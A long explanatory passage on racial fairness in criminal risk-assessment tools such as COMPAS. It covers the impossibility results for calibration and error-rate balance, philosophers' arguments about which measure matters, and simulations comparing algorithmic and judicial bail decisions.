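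If a share PPV of higher-risk labels are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for each right one. For example, if 80 percent are right, there is one wrong label for every four right ones. The number of false positives is this ratio times the number of right labels. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest, and N cancels out.

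Suppose an instrument treats Black and white defendants equally by two of the measures. In both groups, 61 percent of its higher-risk labels prove right, and it misses 35 percent of the people who will have a new arrest. The base rates are those in ProPublica's data, 51.4 and 39.4 percent. For 1,000 people in each group, rounded to whole people, the numbers must be:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
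| People with a new arrest | 514 | 394 |
| Of these, labelled higher risk (65%) | 334 | 256 |
| Wrong higher-risk labels (39% of all such labels) | 214 | 164 |
| People with no new arrest | 486 | 606 |
| False positive rate | 44% | 27% |

The instrument never uses race and makes no error specific to Black defendants, yet its false positive rates differ by 17 points. The Black group has more new arrests to predict, so the instrument correctly labels more people in it high risk. Because the PPV is the same for both groups, more correct labels mean more wrong ones too. The false positive rate also divides those wrong labels by a smaller number of people with no new arrest.

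Equalising the error rates creates the opposite problem. Suppose the false positive rate is 32 percent and the false negative rate 37 percent in both groups, about the same as COMPAS's overall rates. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, 68 percent of Black defendants but only 56 percent of white defendants would then reoffend. Northpointe could fairly object that the same label implied a different likelihood of reoffending depending on the defendant's race.

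A developer could also keep the PPVs and false positive rates equal and let the false negative rates differ. Chouldechova calculated that this would require COMPAS to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, instead of 28 percent. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different threshold for each race. She also finds that even a small difference in PPV gives a developer much more freedom over the error rates.

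How much a false positive matters depends on what the court does with the label. Suppose judges jailed everyone labelled higher risk for a year and jailed no one else. With ProPublica's false positive rates, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants (12 months multiplied by the 21-point gap). If the label instead brought help, such as drug treatment, the same gap could be an advantage for Black defendants.

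### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity applies once a threshold has divided people into two groups. A defender of COMPAS could therefore suspect that the conflict comes from reducing ten scores to two labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They considered scores that state a probability, without any threshold, and set three conditions:

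- **Calibration within groups:** among people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent in each group have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The last two conditions extend error rate balance to scores without a threshold. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

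The proof needs little more than two equations. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people with the outcome. If ten people each have a score of 30 percent, for instance, their scores add up to three, and three of them will have the outcome. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For a group with base rate p, this gives:

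**(1 − p)x + py = p**

For a group with a base rate of 50 percent, the equation simplifies to x + y = 1, and for a group with a base rate of 40 percent, it simplifies to 3x + 2y = 2. The only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who will not have the outcome must get a score of zero, and everyone who will must get a score of 100 percent. No one can predict outcomes that perfectly for real defendants.

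If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, which has many solutions. A court could satisfy all three fairness conditions by giving everyone the average risk as a score, but that score would be useless for deciding whom to release. Equal base rates make it possible for a score to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee that it will.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem therefore does not depend on exact equality, and small differences in base rates need not create large conflicts.

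The theorem also shows that Skeem and Lowenkamp's finding about the PCRA is compatible with the unwarranted gap that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found in New York. Such a gap violates the balance conditions, not calibration. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, even a perfectly calibrated score must have one among people who would commit misconduct, people who would not, or both.

### What the proofs leave open

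The proofs don't show that COMPAS's errors were the smallest possible, so a developer can't use them to excuse errors that better information would prevent. Suppose the instrument in the worked example became more accurate, so that 80 percent of its higher-risk labels proved right and it missed only 20 percent of new arrests. The false positive rates would fall to 21 and 13 percent. Black defendants would still face the higher rate, but the gap would shrink from 17 points to 8, and far fewer people of either race would be labeled wrongly.

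The proofs apply whether or not the difference in base rates reflects a difference in behaviour. Broward County's base rates count arrests, so unequal policing could make the fairness measures conflict even if both groups offended at the same rate.

The proofs also do not establish which measure a court should prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation and conclude that almost any set of risk scores can reasonably be called biased. ProPublica showed that COMPAS failed one plausible standard, and ProPublica's critics showed that it nearly met another. Choosing between those standards requires an argument about what courts owe defendants.

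Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem holds whether an algorithm or a person assigns the scores. If a judge's risk estimates were calibrated for both races and the base rates differed, they would also fail at least one of the balance conditions. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells's estimates of wrongful detention suggest that judges' false positive rates are unequal as well. COMPAS's unequal false positive rates are therefore a reason to prefer unaided judges only if the judges' rates would be lower or more equal.

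## Which measure of fairness should count

When base rates differ between groups, no realistic score can both be calibrated and have equal error rates. This is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether it does, and some think that one side in the COMPAS dispute was measuring something other than fairness.

### The case for calibration

People usually defend calibration by saying that a score should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, turns this into an argument about decisions. Simplified, it runs:

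1. A judge treats the score as an estimate of risk and detains people above some threshold.
2. If the same score goes with different risks for Black and white defendants, a single threshold for scores works as two different thresholds for risk.
3. It is unfair to hold one race to a stricter threshold without a good reason.

A miscalibrated score leads to unfair decisions. The philosopher Long imagines a score of 8 that means an 80 percent chance of a new arrest for white defendants but a 60 percent chance for Black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. Of those detained, 40 percent of the Black defendants would not have been arrested again, compared with 20 percent of the white defendants.

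The premise about judges is the least secure, since a judge may ignore the score. But a table of recommendations like New Jersey's applies the same thresholds to everyone. The last premise leaves room for exceptions, and Long accepts that different thresholds might be justified if jail does more harm to Black defendants and their communities. There is also the practical problem that, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, very few validation studies report how well calibrated an instrument is.

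Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration doesn't give a person's score a fixed meaning. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. In Hu's example, Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80 percent of white people, 80 percent of 20-year-olds, 67.5 percent of women, and 70 percent of white women aged 20. A judge can't determine from calibration by race which of these figures to use for Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and only a perfect predictor could avoid it by being calibrated for every possible group.

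COMPAS scores are close to calibrated by race, but *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that they aren't calibrated by sex. In Broward County, more than 60 percent of men with a score of 7 reoffended, but fewer than half of women with the same score did. A judge who took a Black woman's 7 at face value would probably overestimate her risk, even though a 7 indicates about the same risk for Black and white defendants overall.

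Hu's argument refutes the claim that any two people with the same score have the same risk. Calibration by race still rules out a racial difference in average risk at the same score. Hu considers this little comfort to an individual defendant, but it is relevant to racial disparity, which is a difference between groups. Hu also thinks the reference class problem affects other statistical measures of fairness, so the argument does not support equal error rates.

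### How a calibrated score can discriminate

Long argues only that fairness requires calibration, and accepts that a calibrated score can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how with the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that wants to turn away Black applicants could score everyone by postcode alone. If Black and white people in the same postcode default equally often, the score is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish creditworthy applicants in poorer areas from their neighbours.

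The same thing could happen at a bail hearing. Suppose two neighbourhoods each send 100 people to court. Defendants with a criminal record have a 50 percent risk of misconduct, and those without one a 10 percent risk. Within each neighbourhood, records are equally common among Black and white defendants.

| | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white defendants | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 |
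| Defendants with a record | 60 | 20 |
| Defendants without a record | 40 | 80 |
| Average risk | 34% | 18% |

A crude instrument scores everyone at the average risk of their neighbourhood, and the court jails anyone who scores 30 percent or more. The court therefore jails everyone from Riverside, including 40 people whose own risk is only 10 percent, 32 of them Black. It releases everyone from Hillside, including 20 people whose own risk is 50 percent, 16 of them white. In all, the court jails 80 Black and 20 white defendants.

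If the instrument counted the criminal record instead, the court would jail 52 Black and 28 white defendants. Both instruments are perfectly calibrated by race, so a calibration test can't distinguish them. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a developer can produce the crude version through inexperience as well as malice. A developer who drops a useful input because it correlates with race could also produce something like it.

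### The case for equal error rates

The false positive rate is attractive as a measure because it shows who bears the cost of wrongful detention. The argument for equalising it has three premises:

1. Jail seriously harms a person who would have stayed out of trouble.
2. Courts should protect such people from that harm equally, whatever their race.
3. The false positive rate measures how exposed each group is to it.

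Nobody in this debate disputes the harm. Long accepts something like the second premise when the facts are known. If a court knew which defendants were harmless but had to jail some of them anyway, it would have to give each the same chance of going free. But Long rejects the third premise for real courts, which don't know who is harmless and so can only act on estimates of risk.

Hellman, a law professor, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that calibration bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while error rates bear on what the judge should do. Because fairness usually concerns how people act, Hellman thinks calibration is the wrong kind of measure for it.

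This distinction is too sharp for bail, because judges detain people based on their beliefs about risk. Long's example shows how a false belief can lead to unequal treatment.

Hellman's own measure is the ratio between the two error rates. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about 1.6 times their false negative rate. For white defendants, it was about half their false negative rate. COMPAS therefore tended to err towards caution with Black defendants and towards leniency with white ones. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data contain bias or that the score compounds an earlier injustice, but doesn't claim that they are unfair in themselves. A score would compound an injustice if, for example, biased policing had given someone a longer record and the score then rated them a higher risk because of it.

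### Why one threshold produces unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel give the main statistical argument against reading unequal error rates as bias. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk, which is either 60 percent or 20 percent, and detains everyone with a risk of at least 50 percent. It applies this rule to two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained (60% risk) | 50 | 20 |
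| Released (20% risk) | 50 | 80 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 40 | 28 |
| Would not commit misconduct | 60 | 72 |
| Detained but would not commit misconduct | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

The court has treated any two people with the same risk identically, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group A as in group B. This is because half of group A is high-risk, compared with a fifth of group B, and some high-risk people turn out to be harmless.

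Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A test for a double standard should focus on people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. The error rates also count people far from the threshold, so the rates vary with the distribution of risk in each group even when the threshold is the same. The test of marginal defendants in Miami and Philadelphia was designed to avoid this problem.

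The false positive rate can also improve when a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose police start arresting people from group A for minor drug offences. Another 100 people, each with a 20 percent risk of misconduct, come to court, and the court releases them all. Eighty of them would commit no misconduct, so the group's false positive rate falls from 33 to 14 percent. By this measure the court has become fairer to group A, although the only change is that police arrest more of its members.

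Making predictions worse can also equalize false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel took a model of violent rearrest in Broward County and deliberately blurred its scores for Black defendants. With a fixed threshold, the false positive rates became equal only when the area under the curve for those scores had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

Hellman's warning sign appears in this example even though the court has made no error about anyone's risk. The false positive rate is 1.3 times the false negative rate in group A and a fifth of it in group B. Hellman acknowledges that the measure can mislead. Unequal ratios are therefore a reason to investigate how the developers built the score, but they are weak evidence of bias by themselves.

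Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that courts should usually treat people with similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. The risk threshold for detention should depend on how the harm of jail compares with the harm it prevents. If a crime does twice as much harm as detaining someone, for example, the court should detain people with at least a 50 percent risk of committing one.

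This standard depends heavily on the accuracy of the risk estimates. As Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise, if police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, estimates based on arrests will overstate that group's risk relative to others, and a single threshold will treat its members more harshly than other people who behave the same way.

"Similar risk" also depends on which facts the instrument counts. The 60 percent figure is an average for people whose files look alike, and better information might identify the 20 people in group A whom the court jailed unnecessarily.

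Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness build in the interests of the decision-maker, because they define bias as a departure from maximising profit or a similar goal. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between racial groups and within them. For bail, that would mean asking who loses a job or a home under each rule, as well as whether the rule is consistent.

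### Long's student and Hedden's coins

Long illustrates the case against equal false positive rates with an essay course. One discussion section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the other has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and 80 percent of the Bs in each section are correct. In the first section, two of the 20 papers that deserve an A get a B, a false positive rate of 10 percent. In the second, four of the 10 do, a rate of 40 percent.

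Filbert, one of the four misgraded students in the second section, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he were in the other section, because the teacher would have graded his paper by the same standard there. Long argues that nobody can complain of unfairness based on their group membership if it gives them no reason to prefer being in another group. He concludes that unequal false positive rates aren't enough to make a procedure unfair.

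The argument works for Filbert because changing sections would leave his paper as it was. It is less convincing for race. A formula that ignores race would give a Black defendant the same score if he were white and had the same file, but if he were white, his file might well have been different. Police might have stopped him less often, or a prosecutor might have dropped an old charge. He could then have a reason to prefer being white. Long's argument shows that the formula adds no racial double standard of its own, but the process that produced the file could still be unfair. Long accepts that biased arrest data are a problem but argues that equalising false positive rates is the wrong way to fix it.

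Long also allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If a community has a high rate, many of its harmless members are in jail, and the damage to families and neighbourhoods may grow faster than the number of people detained. That extra harm could justify a higher threshold for the group.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and tests eleven proposed criteria at once. In his example, each person gets a coin at random, and a label on the coin states its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label, uses it as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent. Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair, and no other could predict better. But the results can differ by room:

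| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |

Room A has clearer cases than room B, so the algorithm violates all of the eleven criteria except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten can be a requirement of fairness, although violating one might still be evidence of unfairness. His result counts against Northpointe as well as ProPublica, because the predictive parity that Northpointe cited is among the ten.

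### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the coin example leaves out what makes risk scores troubling. A person can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a court can't test a defendant that way, so it has to estimate his risk from how other people with similar records behaved. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging someone by other people's conduct may conflict with a right to be treated as an individual. Such predictions might therefore have to meet extra conditions to be fair, possibly including equal error rates.

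Hedden partly anticipates this reply. He also imagines an algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as reoffending, for people assigned to rooms at random. Its error rates could differ between rooms without being unfair to anyone in them. But he assumes that each person's score matches that person's own probability, which Viganò and colleagues say a court can't know. Their reply shows that the coin example doesn't rule out requiring equal error rates in courts, but it would take a further argument to show that courts must have them.

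Other critics doubt that calibration deserves more weight than other measures of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that nobody thinks a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and sees no reason to judge algorithms differently.

Hu recounts Benjamin Eva's example of an insurance score that overstates old drivers' risk at one level and understates it at another. Because the errors cancel out, Eva thinks the score is fair to old drivers as a group even though it is miscalibrated. Hu answers that this is little consolation to the old drivers whose risk the score overstates. Hu's answer is even stronger for bail, because releasing one Black defendant too readily does not help another who was wrongly jailed.

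Some philosophers look for a compromise. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a weaker version of calibration that is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, part of a 2025 exchange about the impossibility results, argues that feasibility has an important but limited role in deciding what is fair.

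### The economists' measure for judges

Economists judge bail decisions by comparing people with equal misconduct potential, which is closely related to comparing error rates. Among people who would not commit misconduct if released, the racial gap in detention rates is the gap in false positive rates, as Corbett-Davies and Goel define them for bail. Among people who would, it is the gap in false negative rates with the sign reversed. The economists' measure, called unwarranted disparity, is a weighted average of the two detention gaps.

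In the example with groups A and B, 66 percent of the 200 people would not commit misconduct. Their detention rates differ by 22.2 percentage points between the groups. For the other 34 percent, the rates are 75 and 42.9 percent, a difference of 32.1 points. The unwarranted disparity is therefore:

**0.66 × 22.2 + 0.34 × 32.1 ≈ 26 points**

The raw gap in detention rates is 30 points, so this measure classes most of it as unwarranted, even though the court knew everyone's true risk and used one threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel would call the same decisions fair. Calling the gap "unwarranted" means taking a side in the dispute, because it assumes that a difference in risk does not justify treating people differently when they would in fact behave alike.

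The finding that 62 percent of the release gap in New York was unwarranted doesn't by itself show that judges used a double standard. The estimates for marginal defendants in Miami, Philadelphia and New York are better evidence of that. Together, the two findings strengthen the case against judges, because it holds on both views of fairness.

### What the choice means for the remedy claim

The second step of the remedy claim is that the score is less biased than the judge. Its truth can depend on the measure:

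| Measure | Judges without a score | Risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same standard of risk for both races | Estimates from three cities suggest a double standard | One threshold gives one standard, if the estimates are equally accurate for both races |
| Calibration by race | Unknown, because judges don't record a probability | COMPAS and the PCRA come close for new arrests |
| Equal error rates | Estimates suggest they are unequal | COMPAS fails |
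| Equal treatment at equal misconduct potential | New York judges fail | A conventional model built on New York data fails |

Calibration is the least useful measure for comparing risk scores with judges, though defenders of the scores rely heavily on it. A judge who says only "detained" or "released" gives no probability to check. Evidence that COMPAS is calibrated may therefore show that it meets a standard of fairness, but not that it does so better than a judge.

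If fairness means holding everyone to the same standard of risk, a formula has an advantage by design, because a defendant's face can't make it stricter. Much of the remaining dispute is then about the data, especially whether arrests exaggerate one group's risk. A single threshold gives no such advantage if fairness means treating people alike when they would behave alike. Researchers then have to measure how differently such people are treated across groups, both by the score and by the judges it would replace, and the score could turn out to be worse.

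American law doesn't clearly settle which measure courts should use. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection bars officials from acting with a discriminatory purpose. The rules against unjustified discriminatory effects come mostly from statutes on matters such as jobs and housing. Policy documents offer little more help. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that guidelines for AI list many kinds of unfairness but give no way to choose between them. New Jersey's leaflet calls the PSA's factors "bias-free" without naming a measure for testing the claim.

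## Whether scores would decide more fairly than judges if they decided alone

Judges make the final decision in nearly all American bail cases, so researchers have to simulate a court in which a formula decides. They apply a rule based on a risk score to past cases and compare the people it would have jailed with those judges jailed. Most of the gains in these simulations come from the score predicting better than judges do.

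### People and formulas with the same files

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people who had no legal training. Participants recruited online read short descriptions of defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data, including age, sex, charge and record, and predicted who would be arrested again within two years. The majority answer among 20 participants was right for 67 percent of defendants, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Participants also wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones, even when the descriptions left out race.

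But the participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, which is help that judges lack. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with this feedback and got a similar result. They then withheld the feedback and asked about arrests for violent crimes, which only about 11 percent of the defendants had. Participants were right about 60 percent of the time, and COMPAS almost 90 percent.

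That comparison makes COMPAS look better than it should, since predicting no violent arrests at all would have been right 89 percent of the time. The participants erred mostly by predicting far too much violence. Still, formulas also outperformed people when both had fuller case files. Judges work in conditions closer to these, where outcomes are rare and feedback comes late or never. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, call the evidence that instruments predict better than unaided people "substantial".

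Better predictions don't guarantee a smaller racial gap, however. To measure the gap, researchers have to work out whom the formula would jail.

### How to simulate the decisions

Researchers can use scores alone to count the people a rule would jail. But if the rule would release someone a judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done if freed.

Researchers often estimate these missing outcomes from those of released people with similar records, which is called imputation. But judges may have jailed people because of something missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness. In that case, the simulation makes releasing them look safer than it is.

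A method called contraction avoids the guesswork. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 27 of them miss court. A stricter judge with a similar mix of cases releases 80 of 100, and 22 of them miss court. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90 and count the ten with the highest scores as jailed. If eight of those ten missed court, the formula would match the stricter judge's release rate with 19 people missing court instead of 22.

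The researcher knows every outcome in this comparison, but contraction can only test rules stricter than the lenient judges. It can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even those judges jailed.

### A model for New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict who would miss court, using records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The model combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so it can pick up combinations of facts that a points table like the PSA's ignores. Its inputs are age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race or sex.

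The judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released missed court. If the city had jailed the same number of people but selected them by the model's scores, the rate of missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7 percent. Using the scores, it could instead have jailed 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missing court, so readers can easily mistake the 24.7 percent drop for a drop in offending, though new arrests, including those for violence, also fell in the simulation.

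Kleinberg and colleagues then required the model to meet racial constraints while jailing the same total number of people:

| Who chooses, and under what constraint | Change in missed court | Black share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | | 57% |
| Model, no constraint | −24.7% | 60% |
| Model, same racial mix as the judges | −24.6% | 57% |
| Model, equal jailing rates for every race | −23.0% | 49% |

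Without a constraint, the model would have made the jail population slightly more Black than the judges did. Eliminating the racial gap in jailing rates would have reduced the improvement by less than two percentage points. The reduction is small because many defendants of each race have a risk close to the threshold, and jailing a white defendant just below it instead of a Black defendant just above it barely changes the expected number of people who miss court.

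However, the model can equalise jailing rates only by using different thresholds for different races, which a court might well find unconstitutional. So the study shows that a city could reduce both missed court dates and racial disparity, but only if officials set out to reduce the disparity and the law allowed it.

The size of the gains is uncertain too. The main figures depend on imputation, and the 41.9 percent cut in jailing would mean releasing many people whose behaviour on release nobody observed. The model also outperformed stricter judges in a contraction test, which is firmer evidence that it ranks defendants better than they do.

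Judges may also care about things the model doesn't predict. A judge who releases a high-risk single parent may have understood the risk but thought the harm to the children mattered more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted-payoff bias. The economist Ashesh Rambachan has tried to separate such priorities from errors. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't show that the other judges predict well.

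### Equal misconduct potential

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained the same type of model on New York cases from the same period, but had it predict either a missed hearing or a new arrest. They set the threshold to release 73 percent of defendants, the same share the judges had released. They estimated the model's unwarranted disparity, which is the racial gap in release rates among defendants with equal misconduct potential.

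In a longer working paper with the same title, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) also describe a simpler model inspired by the PSA. The gaps, in percentage points, can be set beside those they found for judges:

| | Raw gap in release rates | Gap at equal misconduct potential |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Machine-learning model | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Simpler model | 9.1 | 6.7 |

The comparison between the machine-learning model and the judges is fair as a rough guide. Arnold and colleagues defined the gap for judges in the same way and used the same 595,186 cases and the same estimates of how many white and Black defendants would commit misconduct. The judges' figures are averages adjusted for court and time, so a small difference between the two gaps would mean little, but the model's gap is nearly twice the judges'. The model would release white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points,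 or 11 percent, higher than the rate for Black defendants who would behave the same way.

Most of that gap is among people who would commit misconduct. The published estimates imply these approximate release rates under the model:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble | 85% | 83% |
| Would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |

The difference in the top row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model's main failing is therefore that it misses many risky white defendants while catching a larger share of risky Black ones. Its tendency to detain harmless Black defendants at a higher rate than harmless white ones is much weaker. Anyone who cares mainly about wrongful detention will find the 8-point gap less troubling than it first appears.

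The model also looks different by a standard closer to calibration, which compares misconduct rates among people with the same recommendation. White defendants tended to have a lower rate than Black defendants with the same recommendation, so the recommendations did not overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

Missing outcomes don't explain the result. When Arnold and colleagues measured the gap only among people whom judges had released, it was 1.2 points smaller, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The choice of model matters more. The conventional 12-input model that the same economists built later would release Black defendants at a rate about 5 percent lower than that of comparable white defendants, a gap of roughly 4 points, which is about the same as the judges' gap. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and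 Hull, 2025), the published version of that later work, reports that adjusted models can eliminate the gap and also predict more accurately.

These findings conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues' less than the headlines suggest. In both simulations, using a race-blind model to jail as many people as the judges did would have widened the racial gap. Kleinberg and colleagues got a smaller gap by adding a constraint that Arnold and colleagues left out.

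### A rule that also looks at the charge

*Beyond the Algorithm* (2019), a study by Picard, Watkins and colleagues for the nonprofit Center for Court Innovation (now the Center for Justice Innovation), tested simpler rules. Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA's development, supported the study. The researchers built a points-based instrument that sorts people into five risk categories and applied it to about 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015.

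These are the shares of defendants whom each rule would detain:

| Rule | Black | Hispanic | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% | 27% |
| Top two risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% | about 31% |
| Top risk category only | 22% | 16% | 10% | 18% |
| Violent felony or domestic violence charge | 21% | 19% | 15% | 19% |
| Such a charge and a top-two risk category | 13% | 14% | 13% | 13% |

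Detaining everyone in the top two categories would have widened the detention gap between Black and white defendants from 9 points to 19, partly because this rule would have jailed more people than the judges did. But it would also have jailed fewer white defendants, so the extra detention would have fallen entirely on Black and Hispanic defendants.

A higher threshold would reduce detention for every group. Compared with the judges' decisions, it would cut the number of Black defendants in jail by about 30 percent and the number of white defendants by more than half. The Black detention rate would be 2.2 times the white rate, up from 1.4 times under the judges. Reformers could reasonably prefer this rule to the judges if they want fewer Black people in jail, or reject it if they want to reduce the racial imbalance.

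The rule that combines charge and risk seems to satisfy both reformers because it halves detention and almost closes the gap. Under the instrument's points table, a 35-year-old man arrested for shoplifting gets 24 points if he has three recent misdemeanor convictions, one recent missed hearing and another case still open. The highest risk category starts at 20, so a rule based only on risk would jail him. The combined rule would release him despite his record because shoplifting is not a violent charge.

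The study's figures are hard to reconcile, though. It reports that only 15 percent of white defendants had a violent felony or domestic violence charge. If the combined rule detained 13 percent of white defendants, nearly all of those with such charges must have been in the top two risk categories, yet only 18 percent of all white defendants were. The error rates for the combined rule are also inconsistent with those for the broader rule. Limiting detention to serious charges would reduce the number of people jailed on risk alone, but the racial gap may have nearly disappeared partly because of an error in the figures.

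The researchers also defined risk as any new arrest within two years. Most defendants get out of jail in that time, which reduces the problem of missing outcomes. But only 36 percent of those arrested again were arrested before their original case ended. The instrument therefore mostly predicts arrests that detention before trial would not have prevented.

### A federal simulation with a different result

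Montoya, Skeem and Lowenkamp simulated a release policy for federal courts based on the PTRA. In a 2024 article, Lowenkamp and colleagues cite the result from the team's own unpublished manuscript: detention would fall by 39 percent for Black defendants and 27.3 percent for white defendants. Whatever the detention rates were to start with, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate would change by this factor:

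**(1 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.273) ≈ 0.84**

If Black defendants were initially detained at 1.2 times the white rate, for example, the two rates would end up almost equal. Among the simulated rules without a racial constraint, only the combined charge-and-risk rule in New York narrows the gap more. But the federal result is the hardest to assess, because the article doesn't give the threshold for release or explain how it was inferred what people in jail would have done if released. Lowenkamp also helped develop the PTRA, so an independent test would be valuable.

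### Why the simulations disagree

The threshold accounts for some of the disagreement. In New York, Arnold and colleagues measured a racial gap that grew as their model released fewer people and became statistically undetectable only when the model released almost everyone. A court that uses scores to jail as many people as before should therefore expect a larger racial gap than one that uses the same scores to release many more.

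The decisions a score replaces may matter as much. More than two-thirds of federal defendants are in jail before trial, so a new policy could release many low-risk people. Federal officers already rely heavily on criminal history when they recommend detention. The PTRA also counts employment and education, so replacing the officers' judgment with it could give criminal history less weight. In New York, judges released almost three-quarters of defendants, and recorded characteristics explained only about a quarter of the racial gap in their decisions. A formula based mainly on criminal records could give those records more weight there. This difference would explain why a score could narrow the racial gap in one system and widen it in another, but the simulations don't test that explanation directly.

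The policy for using the score can change the result again, as adding a charge requirement did in the study by Picard and colleagues. The simulations also assume that the rule decides every case, but in a real court the judge can override it.

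## What judges do when they are given a score

Almost every court that uses a risk instrument lets the judge override it, and judges often do. Researchers have studied which defendants benefit from overrides and which are harmed by them in Virginia, Kentucky, Wisconsin and a large mid-Atlantic city. Some overrides favour groups the score treats harshly, such as the young, while others leave Black defendants worse off than white defendants with the same score.

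### A tick box in Virginia

In July 2002 Virginia introduced its Nonviolent Risk Assessment statewide for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whose sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points, which at the time still covered employment and marital status. If the total falls below a cutoff, the cover sheet of the judge's worksheets is marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but they need not explain ignoring this recommendation, because doing so still counts as following the guidelines.

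Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores. They compared people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. These two groups are nearly alike, so a sudden change in sentences at the cutoff is probably a response to the assessment. According to their *Online Appendix* (2023), people just below the cutoff got sentences about 1.75 months shorter than people just above it, in a group with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

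*Judging Risk*, a study of how Virginia's judges used the instrument, found that 46 percent of the people assessed scored as low risk, but only 42 percent of that group received an alternative sentence. This rate varied widely between judges and between court districts.

The state as a whole did not jail fewer people either. Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for eligible defendants with the change for other convicted people over the same years, about 64,700 defendants in all. They estimated that the assessment raised incarceration by 1 percentage point and new felony convictions within three years by 0.8 points, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

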